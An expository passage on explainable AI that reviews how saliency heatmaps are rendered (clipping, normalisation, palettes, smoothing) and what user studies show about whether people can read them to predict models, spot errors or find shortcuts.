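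Setting negative scores to zero hides all evidence against the label. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares maps with and without negative scores for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Keeping the negative scores can show regions of the competing class as counterevidence. Setting them to zero produces a cleaner map that concentrates on the target animal and has better localisation scores.

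Dropping negative scores can be right for a particular purpose. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used scores from four CLIP models to predict which objects people look at while they take in a sentence. The raw scores didn't predict the effect under study for any model. Applying softmax produced the effect for two models, shifting the scores to make the lowest zero produced it for three, and dropping the negative scores produced it for all four. The paper concludes that negative scores are unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. Predicting human gaze is a different task from describing what a model used, so the result doesn't justify dropping negative scores from explanations in general.

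### Stretching every map to the full range

Most software then stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

colour = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Nishankar and colleagues did this to every map in their benchmark because different methods produce scores of very different sizes. This was sensible for their purpose of comparing where the scores lie, but stretching removes all information about how much evidence there was. If three regions score 8, 2 and 0 in one photograph and 0.08, 0.02 and 0 in another, their colour values are 1, 0.25 and 0 in both maps.

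Sundararajan and Taly could check this because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores have a known total. As they randomised the network, the sum of the scores for the original digit approached zero. The maps still had strong colours because the software had stretched each one to the full range of brightness. The last map in the row therefore appeared to show plenty of evidence for a digit that the network no longer recognised. Sundararajan and Taly printed the sum under each map, which is an easy way to prevent this mistake. Using the same scale for all the maps being compared would also work, though the weak maps would then be nearly blank.

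The formula causes another problem when scores can be negative. Suppose "drags" scores −4, "the" scores 0 and "superb" scores 1. Their colour values become 0, 0.8 and 1, so "the", which had no influence, is almost as dark as "superb".

A palette with two colours that meet at zero avoids this. The viewer in *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), made for weather-forecasting models, uses one by default for signed scores. In a map for a humidity forecast over Zurich, red southeast of the city marks temperatures that raised the forecast, and blue near Lyon marks temperatures that lowered it. Places that had no influence are shown in a neutral colour.

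Some procedures deliberately move the zero point. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maps where a network detects a concept such as "building". The raw scores could all have the same sign, which made the map uninformative, so the researchers added a bias term to shift them. One shifted map highlighted the upper-left corner of a photograph, which suggests that the "building" detector responds to sky. The finding is plausible and useful, but the boundary between positive and negative depends on the shift, so viewers need to know that the scores were shifted.

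### Clipping the fireboat

If a few pixels have extreme scores, stretching leaves almost everything else too dark to see. Smilkov and colleagues found that gradient maps could come out almost entirely black, so they capped the scores at the 99th percentile. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues measured how much is hidden when scores are not capped in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019).

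They used the fireboat photograph again, scoring its pixels with integrated gradients and a black baseline. They showed only positive scores, with brightness proportional to the score. The picture highlighted the jets of water on the left, but not those on the right or the boat itself. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which accounted for just 7.7 per cent of the total importance.

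About 150,000 of an image's million pixels would have to be visible to show 80 per cent of the total importance. Sundararajan and colleagues got this figure from 63 images, and it was similar for integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. So a viewer may conclude that the network relied on a few bright spots when most of the importance is spread over a large area in amounts too small to see.

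When the fireboat's pixels are ranked from highest score to lowest, the first pixel's score is about 25 times that of the last pixel needed to reach 75 per cent of the total. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the first pixel gets 255 and that last one gets about 10, which looks black.

Clipping at the 99th percentile treats every higher score as if it were equal to the score at that percentile. This reduces the ratio from 25 to 5:

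| Pixel | Brightness before clipping | Brightness after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 255 | 255 |
| Score at the 99th percentile | 51 | 255 |
| Last pixel needed for 75 per cent of the total | 10 | 51 |

The last pixel is now visible. But the top 1 per cent of pixels now all have the same brightness, even though some of their scores are five times as high as others. Readers can't tell from the finished picture how the scores within that group differ, or where the cut-off was.

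### Smoothing, enlarging and overlaying

Smoothing replaces each score with the average of that score and its neighbours, which can spread colour to places that scored zero. If five pixels in a row score 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, averaging over three at a time gives 0, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Smoothing can also erase strong scores when positive and negative ones cancel out. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that positive and negative scores often lie on either side of an edge, probably because the network detects edges. Scores of 5 and −5 side by side average to zero and leave a blank area if the software smooths before taking absolute values, but they average to 5 and leave a bright area if it takes absolute values first.

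Enlarging a coarse map, such as one from Grad-CAM, has a similar effect. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge a map, gives a score of 4 to a point halfway between cells with scores of 0 and 8, although the explanation method calculated no score for that point.

The palette then affects which differences in score people notice. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a rainbow palette, from dark blue for unimportant areas to red for important ones. The paper acknowledges that rainbow palettes are controversial but follows the norm for saliency maps. These palettes can mislead because their colours don't change evenly. The step from green to yellow may look like a boundary even if the scores rise steadily, and yellow, in the middle of the scale, is brighter than the red at the top.

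Overlaying a map on a photograph mixes their colours. Suppose the map's red has a brightness of 200 and the overlay is half transparent. The result is 100 over a black pixel and about 228 over a white one, so the same score appears in two different colours. Sundararajan and colleagues reduce the confusion by turning the photograph grey, so that at least its colours can't be mistaken for the map's. GeoXplain lets users adjust the transparency or replace the filled colours with contour lines. Its developers also compare the rendered colours, transparency and smoothing with reference images. This checks only how the map is drawn, and the scores need separate tests. The developers have not yet evaluated the design with weather scientists.

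### Four principles in conflict

Sundararajan and colleagues propose four principles for drawing heatmaps, and no picture can fully satisfy all of them.

| Principle | What it requires | What can conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical integrity | Brightness in proportion to the score, and different colours for positive and negative | Clipping, smoothing and outlines |
| Coverage | Most of the total importance is visible | Proportional brightness |
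| Morphological clarity | Clear shapes without scattered specks | Showing every score |
| Layer separation | The map and the photograph are both easy to see | A filled overlay |

Even when brightness is proportional to the score, a score twice as high may not look twice as bright, because people don't perceive brightness linearly. To make shapes clearer, Sundararajan and colleagues fill small holes in the map and remove small isolated spots. If a network relies on a fine texture that looks like noise, this removes part of a correct explanation, so they advise offering the clean-up as a separate setting.

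Software can keep the explanation visually separate from the photograph by outlining the most important regions and leaving the photograph uncovered. It selects every pixel whose score isn't zero, groups neighbouring selected pixels, adds up the scores in each group and keeps the groups with the highest totals. An outline makes everything inside it look equally important and everything outside it look irrelevant, so it loses most of the information about the relative sizes of the scores.

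Five ophthalmologists tested these compromises on photographs of the retina. Two of them assessed each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and then chose which of two pictures of the same scores better supported their assessment. They preferred the unclipped version to the clipped one by about two to one on 87 photographs, and outlines to the clipped version by about the same ratio on 51 photographs.

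The doctors rejected clipping mainly because it highlighted features they considered irrelevant, whereas the unclipped maps more often missed important ones. The clipping was stronger than for the fireboat. It capped scores at the 95th percentile and set the lowest 30 per cent to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that this was probably too aggressive and suggest giving users a slider to adjust it.

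These preferences are weak evidence about which picture represents the scores best. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the photograph that is not a sign of the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the network learned to use the notch because certain cameras had taken more photographs of certain kinds of cases. A doctor would reasonably count the notch as irrelevant, but a developer needs to see it. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend labelling each picture with the class and its score, and saying whether the colours distinguish positive from negative evidence, which conflicts with none of the four principles.

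### One number per word

According to a footnote in the same paper, text avoids these problems because each word has one number, which software can show readers without a picture. This may be true of printed numbers, but most text explanations colour the words instead. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read those colours as intended.

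Fifty people recruited online each saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words in shades of red. The shades came from random scores, different for each participant, but the participants believed that the colours explained a model's judgement of whether a review was positive. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important the word had been to the model, which gave 7,500 ratings. Because the colours had no systematic connection with the words, any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings must have come from the reader.

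The colour had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly read the heatmap as intended. But other things also shifted their ratings:

- Words of about eight letters got the highest ratings. In the same shade of red, "plot" would tend to seem less important than "dialogue". Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer word has a larger coloured area, although this doesn't explain why ratings fell again for even longer words.
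- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if participants were partly rating how important the word was to themselves.
- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.
- A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence had stronger colours.

The comments support the idea that people mixed in their own opinions. One participant gave a coloured full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation should matter. A heatmap should be able to reveal that a model relies on punctuation, but this participant discounted the evidence. Several participants also compared the shades with one another because the screen didn't show the lightest or darkest possible red.

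Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw Shapley values. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect:

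| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour's rank in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters and grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only word length had an effect every time. The study with integrated gradients had just 3,000 ratings of ordinary heatmaps, so it may have missed smaller effects. The effects of the other factors seem to depend on the language, the task or the kind of text, so a designer can't assume they will appear in a new setting.

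Jacovi and colleagues mainly studied whether the colour of one word affects how important the next one seems to readers. In text such as "in New York since", "New" and "York" have separate scores, but readers treat them as a unit. When the scores were random, a medium-red "York" tended to seem more important after a darker "New". The effect was reversed between words that don't form a phrase, so "since" seemed less important beside a dark "York".

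The influence of the left neighbour also differed from that of the right one. With Shapley values, however, the right neighbour in a phrase had the clearer effect, and the direction of that effect depended on how strong the rated word's own colour was. Jacovi and colleagues describe their result as proof that such influence exists in one plausible setting. The result is good evidence that people don't read each word's colour in isolation, but it is too inconsistent to predict how they will read a particular sentence.

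### Bars, corrected colours, phrases and sentences

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their study with integrated gradients. Each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 as bar charts and 50 with corrected colours.

The bar charts had one bar per word, separate from the text. All bars were equally wide and had the same limits of 0 and 1. The charts eliminated the effect of word length, which supports the explanation that larger coloured areas seem more important. The effect of a word's rank in the sentence remained, although the fixed limits should have made it easier to judge each word by itself. Ratings were also slightly lower overall with the bar charts.

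To correct the colours, Schuff and colleagues used the ratings from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Software then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. The statistical model predicted that this would remove 84 to 100 per cent of the bias in three published examples. With real participants, the correction eliminated the drift in ratings over the session, but word length still distorted the ratings, in a different way than before. The correction can also give two words with the same score different colours, so a reader who compares them with a legend will get the wrong number.

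Given these neighbour effects, it is unclear whether software should colour single words at all. Jacovi and colleagues doubt that it should, but they did not test an alternative. Colouring whole phrases would be easy with integrated gradients, because adding the scores of "New" and "York" keeps the total correct. But it would hide cases where the words have opposite effects. If "not" scores −3 and "bad" scores 3, the phrase "not bad" scores 0, so it gets no colour.

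Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, replace the colours with sentences. One of their methods searches for high-scoring words and phrases and inserts them into fixed templates. The other gives GPT-3.5 the text with a score in brackets after each word and asks for an explanation. A sentence can't mention every score, so Feldhus and colleagues measure how much it leaves out:

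coverage = sum of the absolute scores of the words mentioned / sum of all absolute scores

If "superb" scores 5, "cried" 2 and "drags" −3, an explanation that mentions only "superb" and "cried" has a coverage of 0.7. Searching for phrases gives lower coverage than listing the highest-scoring single words, because a phrase may include unimportant words. Feldhus and colleagues accept the lower coverage because they consider phrases easier to interpret.

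Ten people with a background in computational linguistics compared the written explanations with heatmaps and with plain lists of important words. They generally found both kinds of written explanation easier to understand. They were also best at guessing the classifier's answer when they had GPT-3.5's explanations. But GPT-3.5 sometimes described the scores incorrectly. For a news item that the classifier had labelled "Business", it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the words with the lowest scores.

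Eight of the participants also rated statements about the explanations from 1 to 5. They rated the usefulness of text summaries at 4.75 and of associations and context at 4.50, but that of numerical scores at only 2.38. They therefore valued the material GPT-3.5 had added more than the content of the original map. The added material may also have helped them guess the classifier's answer, even though the researchers had removed the label and similar words. Templates are safer because they can only repeat words and scores from the map. Participants also found them more concise, at 4.00 against 2.38 for GPT-3.5, but missed the variety and context. The low rating for numerical scores suggests that printing them, as the footnote proposed, would be unpopular, though accurate.

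### Legible colours and poor judgements

Labarta and colleagues identify three properties that make an explanation understandable. It is legible if people can see its parts clearly, readable if they can easily work out what those parts mean, and interpretable if they can draw conclusions about the model from it. In March 2025 they tested whether the palette affects these properties. They showed 455 people 16 images with heatmaps and asked them to judge whether the model's prediction was correct. Each participant saw maps from one method (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME) in three palettes. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm runs from a softer blue to a softer red, and Cividis is designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

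Participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, because the published figures imply that about half of the predictions were correct. Participants accepted 70 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 67 per cent of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was 73 per cent. Before this, 58 per cent had described their experience with such explanations as intermediate or advanced. The choice of palette made no significant difference to accuracy.

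Of the 455 participants, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. They were about as accurate as the others, but they were less confident, made more effort and felt less efficient. The table shows the size of these gaps on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every participant without an impairment had a better rating than every participant with one.

| Palette | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
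|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Cividis did worse than BWR, although it was the only one of the three designed for accessibility. This is a reason to test palettes with the people who will use them, but not to abandon Cividis. The group included people with low vision and other impairments, whom a palette for colour blindness may not help. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are also far too large for gaps of this size between groups of 377 and 78 people, which suggests that those comparisons used fewer participants. If so, the differences between palettes are less certain than they look in the table.

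Labarta and colleagues conclude that colours affect how people experience a heatmap but not how well they judge the model. The first claim is well supported for people with visual impairments, but the task makes the second doubtful. A heatmap shows what a prediction depended on, which is often not enough to tell whether the prediction is correct. If a network labels a rowing boat "boat" because of the lake, someone who reads the map correctly may still reject the right answer. Participants' accuracy was also close to chance with all three palettes, so a bad palette could hardly have lowered it.

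## What people learn from a heatmap

A viewer who reads a heatmap's colours correctly, despite distractions such as palette and word length, may benefit in four different ways. Papers often call all of them "understanding" or "usefulness":

- The viewer feels informed. Researchers measure this by asking people to rate statements such as "I understand how the model works".
- The viewer can predict the model. In forward simulation, people say what the model will answer, whether or not that answer would be right.
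- The viewer notices errors. People see one of the model's answers and say whether it is correct.
- The viewer makes better decisions. Researchers compare people who have heatmaps with people who don't, and with the model on its own.

A heatmap that helps people predict a network's answers may not help them notice its mistakes or make better decisions. Someone who learns from heatmaps that a network answers "boat" whenever an image contains water can predict its answers very well. To notice that it has mislabelled a swan, they also need to recognise a swan, and then they hardly need the heatmap. Better decisions require overruling the network when it is wrong and accepting its answer when it is right, so a heatmap that makes people doubt every answer could do as much harm as good.

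People's feelings about a network are a poor guide to its accuracy. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, students put more trust in the less accurate networks.

### Predicting an invented classifier

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how correct a heatmap has to be before people can use it to predict a model's output. Photographs are poorly suited to this question because someone who sees a beagle can guess that the model will output "beagle" without using the heatmap. The study therefore used time series, drawn as wandering curves with no labels on the axes. Each curve contained an added peak, which made it class A, or an added valley, which made it class B. The random wandering produced other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one.

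Baer and colleagues wrote the rule behind the task themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct heatmap for every curve and could make it wrong by an exact amount. They moved the highlighted stretch sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the added peak or valley. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one quality. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without feedback, and the heatmap stayed on screen throughout.

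| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Correct test predictions | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People's accuracy clearly fell when the maps' correctness dropped from 100 to 70 per cent, but not measurably further at 55 per cent. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold, though people with the 70 per cent maps were already close to the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. It is unclear whether accuracy fell between 100 and 85 per cent correctness, because the data fit anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2.

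Participants' scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. With maps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task at all.

Some people also predicted well without being able to say what they based their predictions on. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 correctly named the peaks and valleys, 9 named a wrong pattern and 2 reported none. The other 11 may have learned to link a shape with a class without finding words for it, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Conversely, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern with the 85 per cent maps got fewer than 16 predictions right.

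Participants' sense of understanding had little to do with their accuracy. Among those shown fully correct maps, 59 per cent said they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown maps that were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still said so, although that group hardly beat guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

Baer and colleagues gained this control by making the task less realistic. Knowledge of dogs might help a person see past a wrong heatmap of a dog, or make a wrong but plausible one more convincing, and a test with wandering curves can't show which. Real heatmaps also go wrong in ways other than shifting sideways. Because every participant had a heatmap, it is unclear whether the 70 per cent maps were merely useless or drew people's attention to the wrong place. The study also doesn't provide a minimum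 score for real heatmaps, because nobody knows how to convert a real network's deletion score into "70 per cent correct".

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested forward simulation on photographs with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied five images with the network's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice. They therefore had to learn a rule and remember it, whereas Baer's participants could keep looking at the heatmap.

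The three tasks each used a different network. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart. The third was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the animal tasks, half of each network's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit.

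| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map of what catches the eye | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last row is a control that doesn't use the network. Grad-CAM helped a lot with the wolves. After the final round, participants who saw its heatmaps predicted 84 per cent of the answers, against 63 per cent without heatmaps. No method helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was among the worst methods for wolves and the best for leaves, so no fixed ranking of methods fits both tasks. Colin and colleagues also computed deletion scores and found that they didn't predict which methods helped people, and that methods with better scores were, if anything, less useful.

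### Accepting and rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them whether each label was right. Some groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Another group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, which a different network made without using any information from the classifier. Another saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

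| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, and half of those errors arose because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group did on the dog photographs. Grad-CAM did no better than a map made without the classifier.

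On the altered dog photographs, showing people a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make them accept wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap often covers a broad part of the dog without singling out a feature that distinguishes the breed. To someone who can't tell the breeds apart, this highlighting seems to support any breed label.

The results favoured heatmaps more on unaltered photographs, with each type of photograph weighted by how often it occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the network alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence was high enough, was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. But people shown the map of the eye-catching object also beat the network alone, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the photograph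 more carefully. On dogs, the network alone scored 81.1 per cent, and people did worse with or without heatmaps.

Localisation scores barely predicted when a heatmap would help, and their correlation with people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, five people with Grad-CAM averaged 68 per cent and six with similar photographs averaged 77 per cent, so there was no sign that heatmaps help experts more than photographs do.

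Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared participants' feelings and abilities with computed metrics in one experiment. They gave each of 166 information technology graduates heatmaps from one of three methods. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their heatmaps, estimated how often the network got that class right, and judged which of six further images it would classify correctly.

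| | Average error of the estimate | Wrong judgements on single images | Deletion area (lower is better) | Share of the map inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% | 0.127 | 39% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 points | 39% | 0.069 | 44% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% | 0.128 | 41% |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, including both in the table, despite having failed the original randomisation checks. People did best with Grad-CAM, though its lead over guided backpropagation on single images could be due to chance. Trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three methods, and 96 per cent of participants agreed that they had learned how to evaluate a classifier with these maps. Nobody worked without heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with any of the three methods than they would have with no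 heatmap.

Faithfulness can still matter to people, even though all three studies found a mismatch between computed metrics and human results. Baer and colleagues object that the methods compared differ in sharpness, size and clutter as well as correctness. Any of those other differences could affect people more than a small difference in a deletion score. When Baer's team changed only correctness, and by a large amount, it did affect human results.

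### Finding a shortcut

Heatmaps have been most useful for exposing shortcuts, which are features that correlate with a label in the training data but have nothing to do with its meaning. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves, asked people whether they trusted it, and found that LIME's explanations helped them detect the problem. Colin and colleagues' version of the task provides stronger evidence because it measured whether people could predict the network's output, not only whether they trusted it. In another case, heatmaps for a horse classifier highlighted a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs.

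Heatmaps work well in these cases. The shortcut lies outside the animal, so its location is nearly all the viewer needs to know. The viewer can also easily confirm the shortcut by removing the tag, or pasting it onto a picture of something else, and running the model again.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which a marker was added to one corner of the training images. The network was right 98 per cent of the time on marked images and 63 per cent of the time on clean ones. On marked images, the highest value of the saliency map was in that corner 96 per cent of the time, and the highest value of the Grad-CAM map was always there. On clean images, Grad-CAM still peaked in the same corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the saliency map, even though the corner was empty. A bright patch over an empty corner might well make a viewer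 suspicious.

Going through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and some shortcuts are invisible. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, though clinicians generally can't see how. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present OSCAR, a method that looks for shortcuts across a whole dataset:

1. Besides the network under audit, train one on data in which the label and the suspected attribute are unrelated, and another to predict the attribute itself.
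2. Divide every image into the same regions and rank them by their average importance in each network's heatmaps.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images.
4. Measure how far the audited network's ranking agrees with the attribute predictor's, after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

A high correlation suggests that the audited network uses the attribute, and the regions that contribute most to the correlation show where. In one experiment, all but 50 of the 10,000 training photographs showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. The correlation was 0.96, and it fell as Achara and colleagues added more exceptions. Dimming the regions they had found improved accuracy for the group on which the network did worst. But the method can't be used until somebody names the attribute and supplies labels for it.

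A heatmap of a text model may give readers little sign that the model relies on a shortcut. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment on reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so only the articles carried any information about the label. The model reached over 97 per cent accuracy, but its attention maps put just 8.6 per cent of the weight on articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words. The paper calls this barely better than random.

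### Shortcuts nobody suspected

In the famous cases, the shortcut is easy to see once someone has pointed it out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody has pointed it out. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that didn't have it, and kept only networks that then switched to the linked class more than 85 per cent of the time. For comparison, they used normal networks that switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

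When the test images contained the shortcut, gradient heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes, though they did less well with the blur. Someone who already suspects a shortcut can test such images, but someone who doesn't may look only at clean ones, where the heatmaps of the shortcut networks didn't differ reliably from those of normal networks. The methods also marked the tag for networks that didn't rely on it.

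Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect the faulty models. With a warning, the heatmaps still didn't help. The only explanation that did measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, and it helped only when the shortcut was visible.

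The tasks differed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for wolves. Colin's participants saw a background in every picture and could check their guesses against 15 of the network's answers. They also did best with Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues didn't test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds do it. The practical advice from Adebayo and colleagues is still sound. They suggest using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion, on images that contain the suspected feature and for the class it goes with.

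### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A hospital may care less about shortcuts in general than about whether the model is wrong about the next patient. Many people hope that a doctor will notice when the model "looks" in the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked, without involving human readers, whether the maps contain signs that the model is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the networks reported were false.

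For each finding, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a false one, where 50 per cent means that the map is no guide at all. These are the results for their convolutional network with Grad-CAM:

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's concentration on the chest | 48% | 49% | 62% |
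| Network's confidence | 65% | 61% | 69% |

Confidence was a better guide than the heatmap to whether a finding was correct everywhere. Using the heatmap as well as confidence never helped by more than about one percentage point, and in Hanoi it made the results worse. At the same level of confidence, concentrated maps were slightly more common with errors at the training hospital but more common with correct findings in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital failed at the other.

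Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks that end in global average pooling, a class activation map is just the class score split up by location, so it can't provide independent evidence about whether that score is right.

A radiologist might spot something that this single number doesn't capture, such as a map centred on a rib when the finding is in the lung. But in a randomised study they cite, showing clinicians explanations did not make up for the harm done by a systematically biased model.

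### Where, but not what

A heatmap that is red over a ball doesn't show whether the model responded to the ball's round outline, its fuzzy texture or its colour. To find out, someone has to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the ball, and run the model again.

Colin and colleagues think this gap explains why heatmaps didn't help with the foxes. Someone who knows that a network uses the ears still doesn't know whether it responds to pointed ears or broad ones. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. For the foxes, similarity was high with every method. Three tasks aren't enough to prove the explanation, since they also differ in other respects, but it fits the leaf task, where a viewer who knows where to look can see a difference in the veins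 or the edge. It also fits the curve task, where 31 of Baer and colleagues' 51 participants named the wrong pattern even with perfectly placed heatmaps.

In text, the location is a word, and the missing part is how the word combined with others. Take two invented classifiers, where a positive score means a favourable review:

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
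| "good" | 2 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −3 |
| "not good" | −3 | −3 |

Classifier A has learned that "not" reverses "good", while classifier B ignores "good" and penalises every "not". Both give the same Shapley values for the phrase "not good". In classifier A, "good" contributes 2 when it is added before "not" and −2 when it is added after, which averages to 0, and "not" gets −3. Both heatmaps therefore leave "good" blank and colour "not" as strongly negative. A reader would naturally assume that the model accounts for the negation, but only A does. Running both models on "good" alone would reveal the difference, because the word would raise only A's score.

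*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) reproduces a real case in which different methods produced three heatmaps for the words "used to be my favorite" in a restaurant review. The phrase is a complaint, although "favorite" on its own is praise. A reader who prefers the heatmap whose colours match a person's reading of the phrase is assuming that the model combines the words as a person does.

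Some models name the features behind their answers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have defined, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then derives its answer from them. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 dermatology practitioners diagnosing skin conditions and 104 people playing blackjack. Some groups also saw heatmaps. The explanations brought people's answers closer to the model's, which helps only when the model is right, but didn't make people significantly more accurate.

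### Evidence that people can check

Visual evidence did help in a study of questions about scanned documents, such as "What is the name of the University?" In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) built a model that first makes a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question, then uses it to predict a rectangle around the answer. The model crops the page to that rectangle and reads the answer from the crop alone.

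Seventeen participants judged six of the model's answers, four right and two wrong. They accepted the right ones 88 per cent of the time and recognised the wrong ones 91 per cent. For six other questions, they saw the page, the heatmap and the rectangle but not the model's answer, and had to answer themselves. They answered correctly 88 per cent of the time when the model had been right and 15 per cent when it had been wrong.

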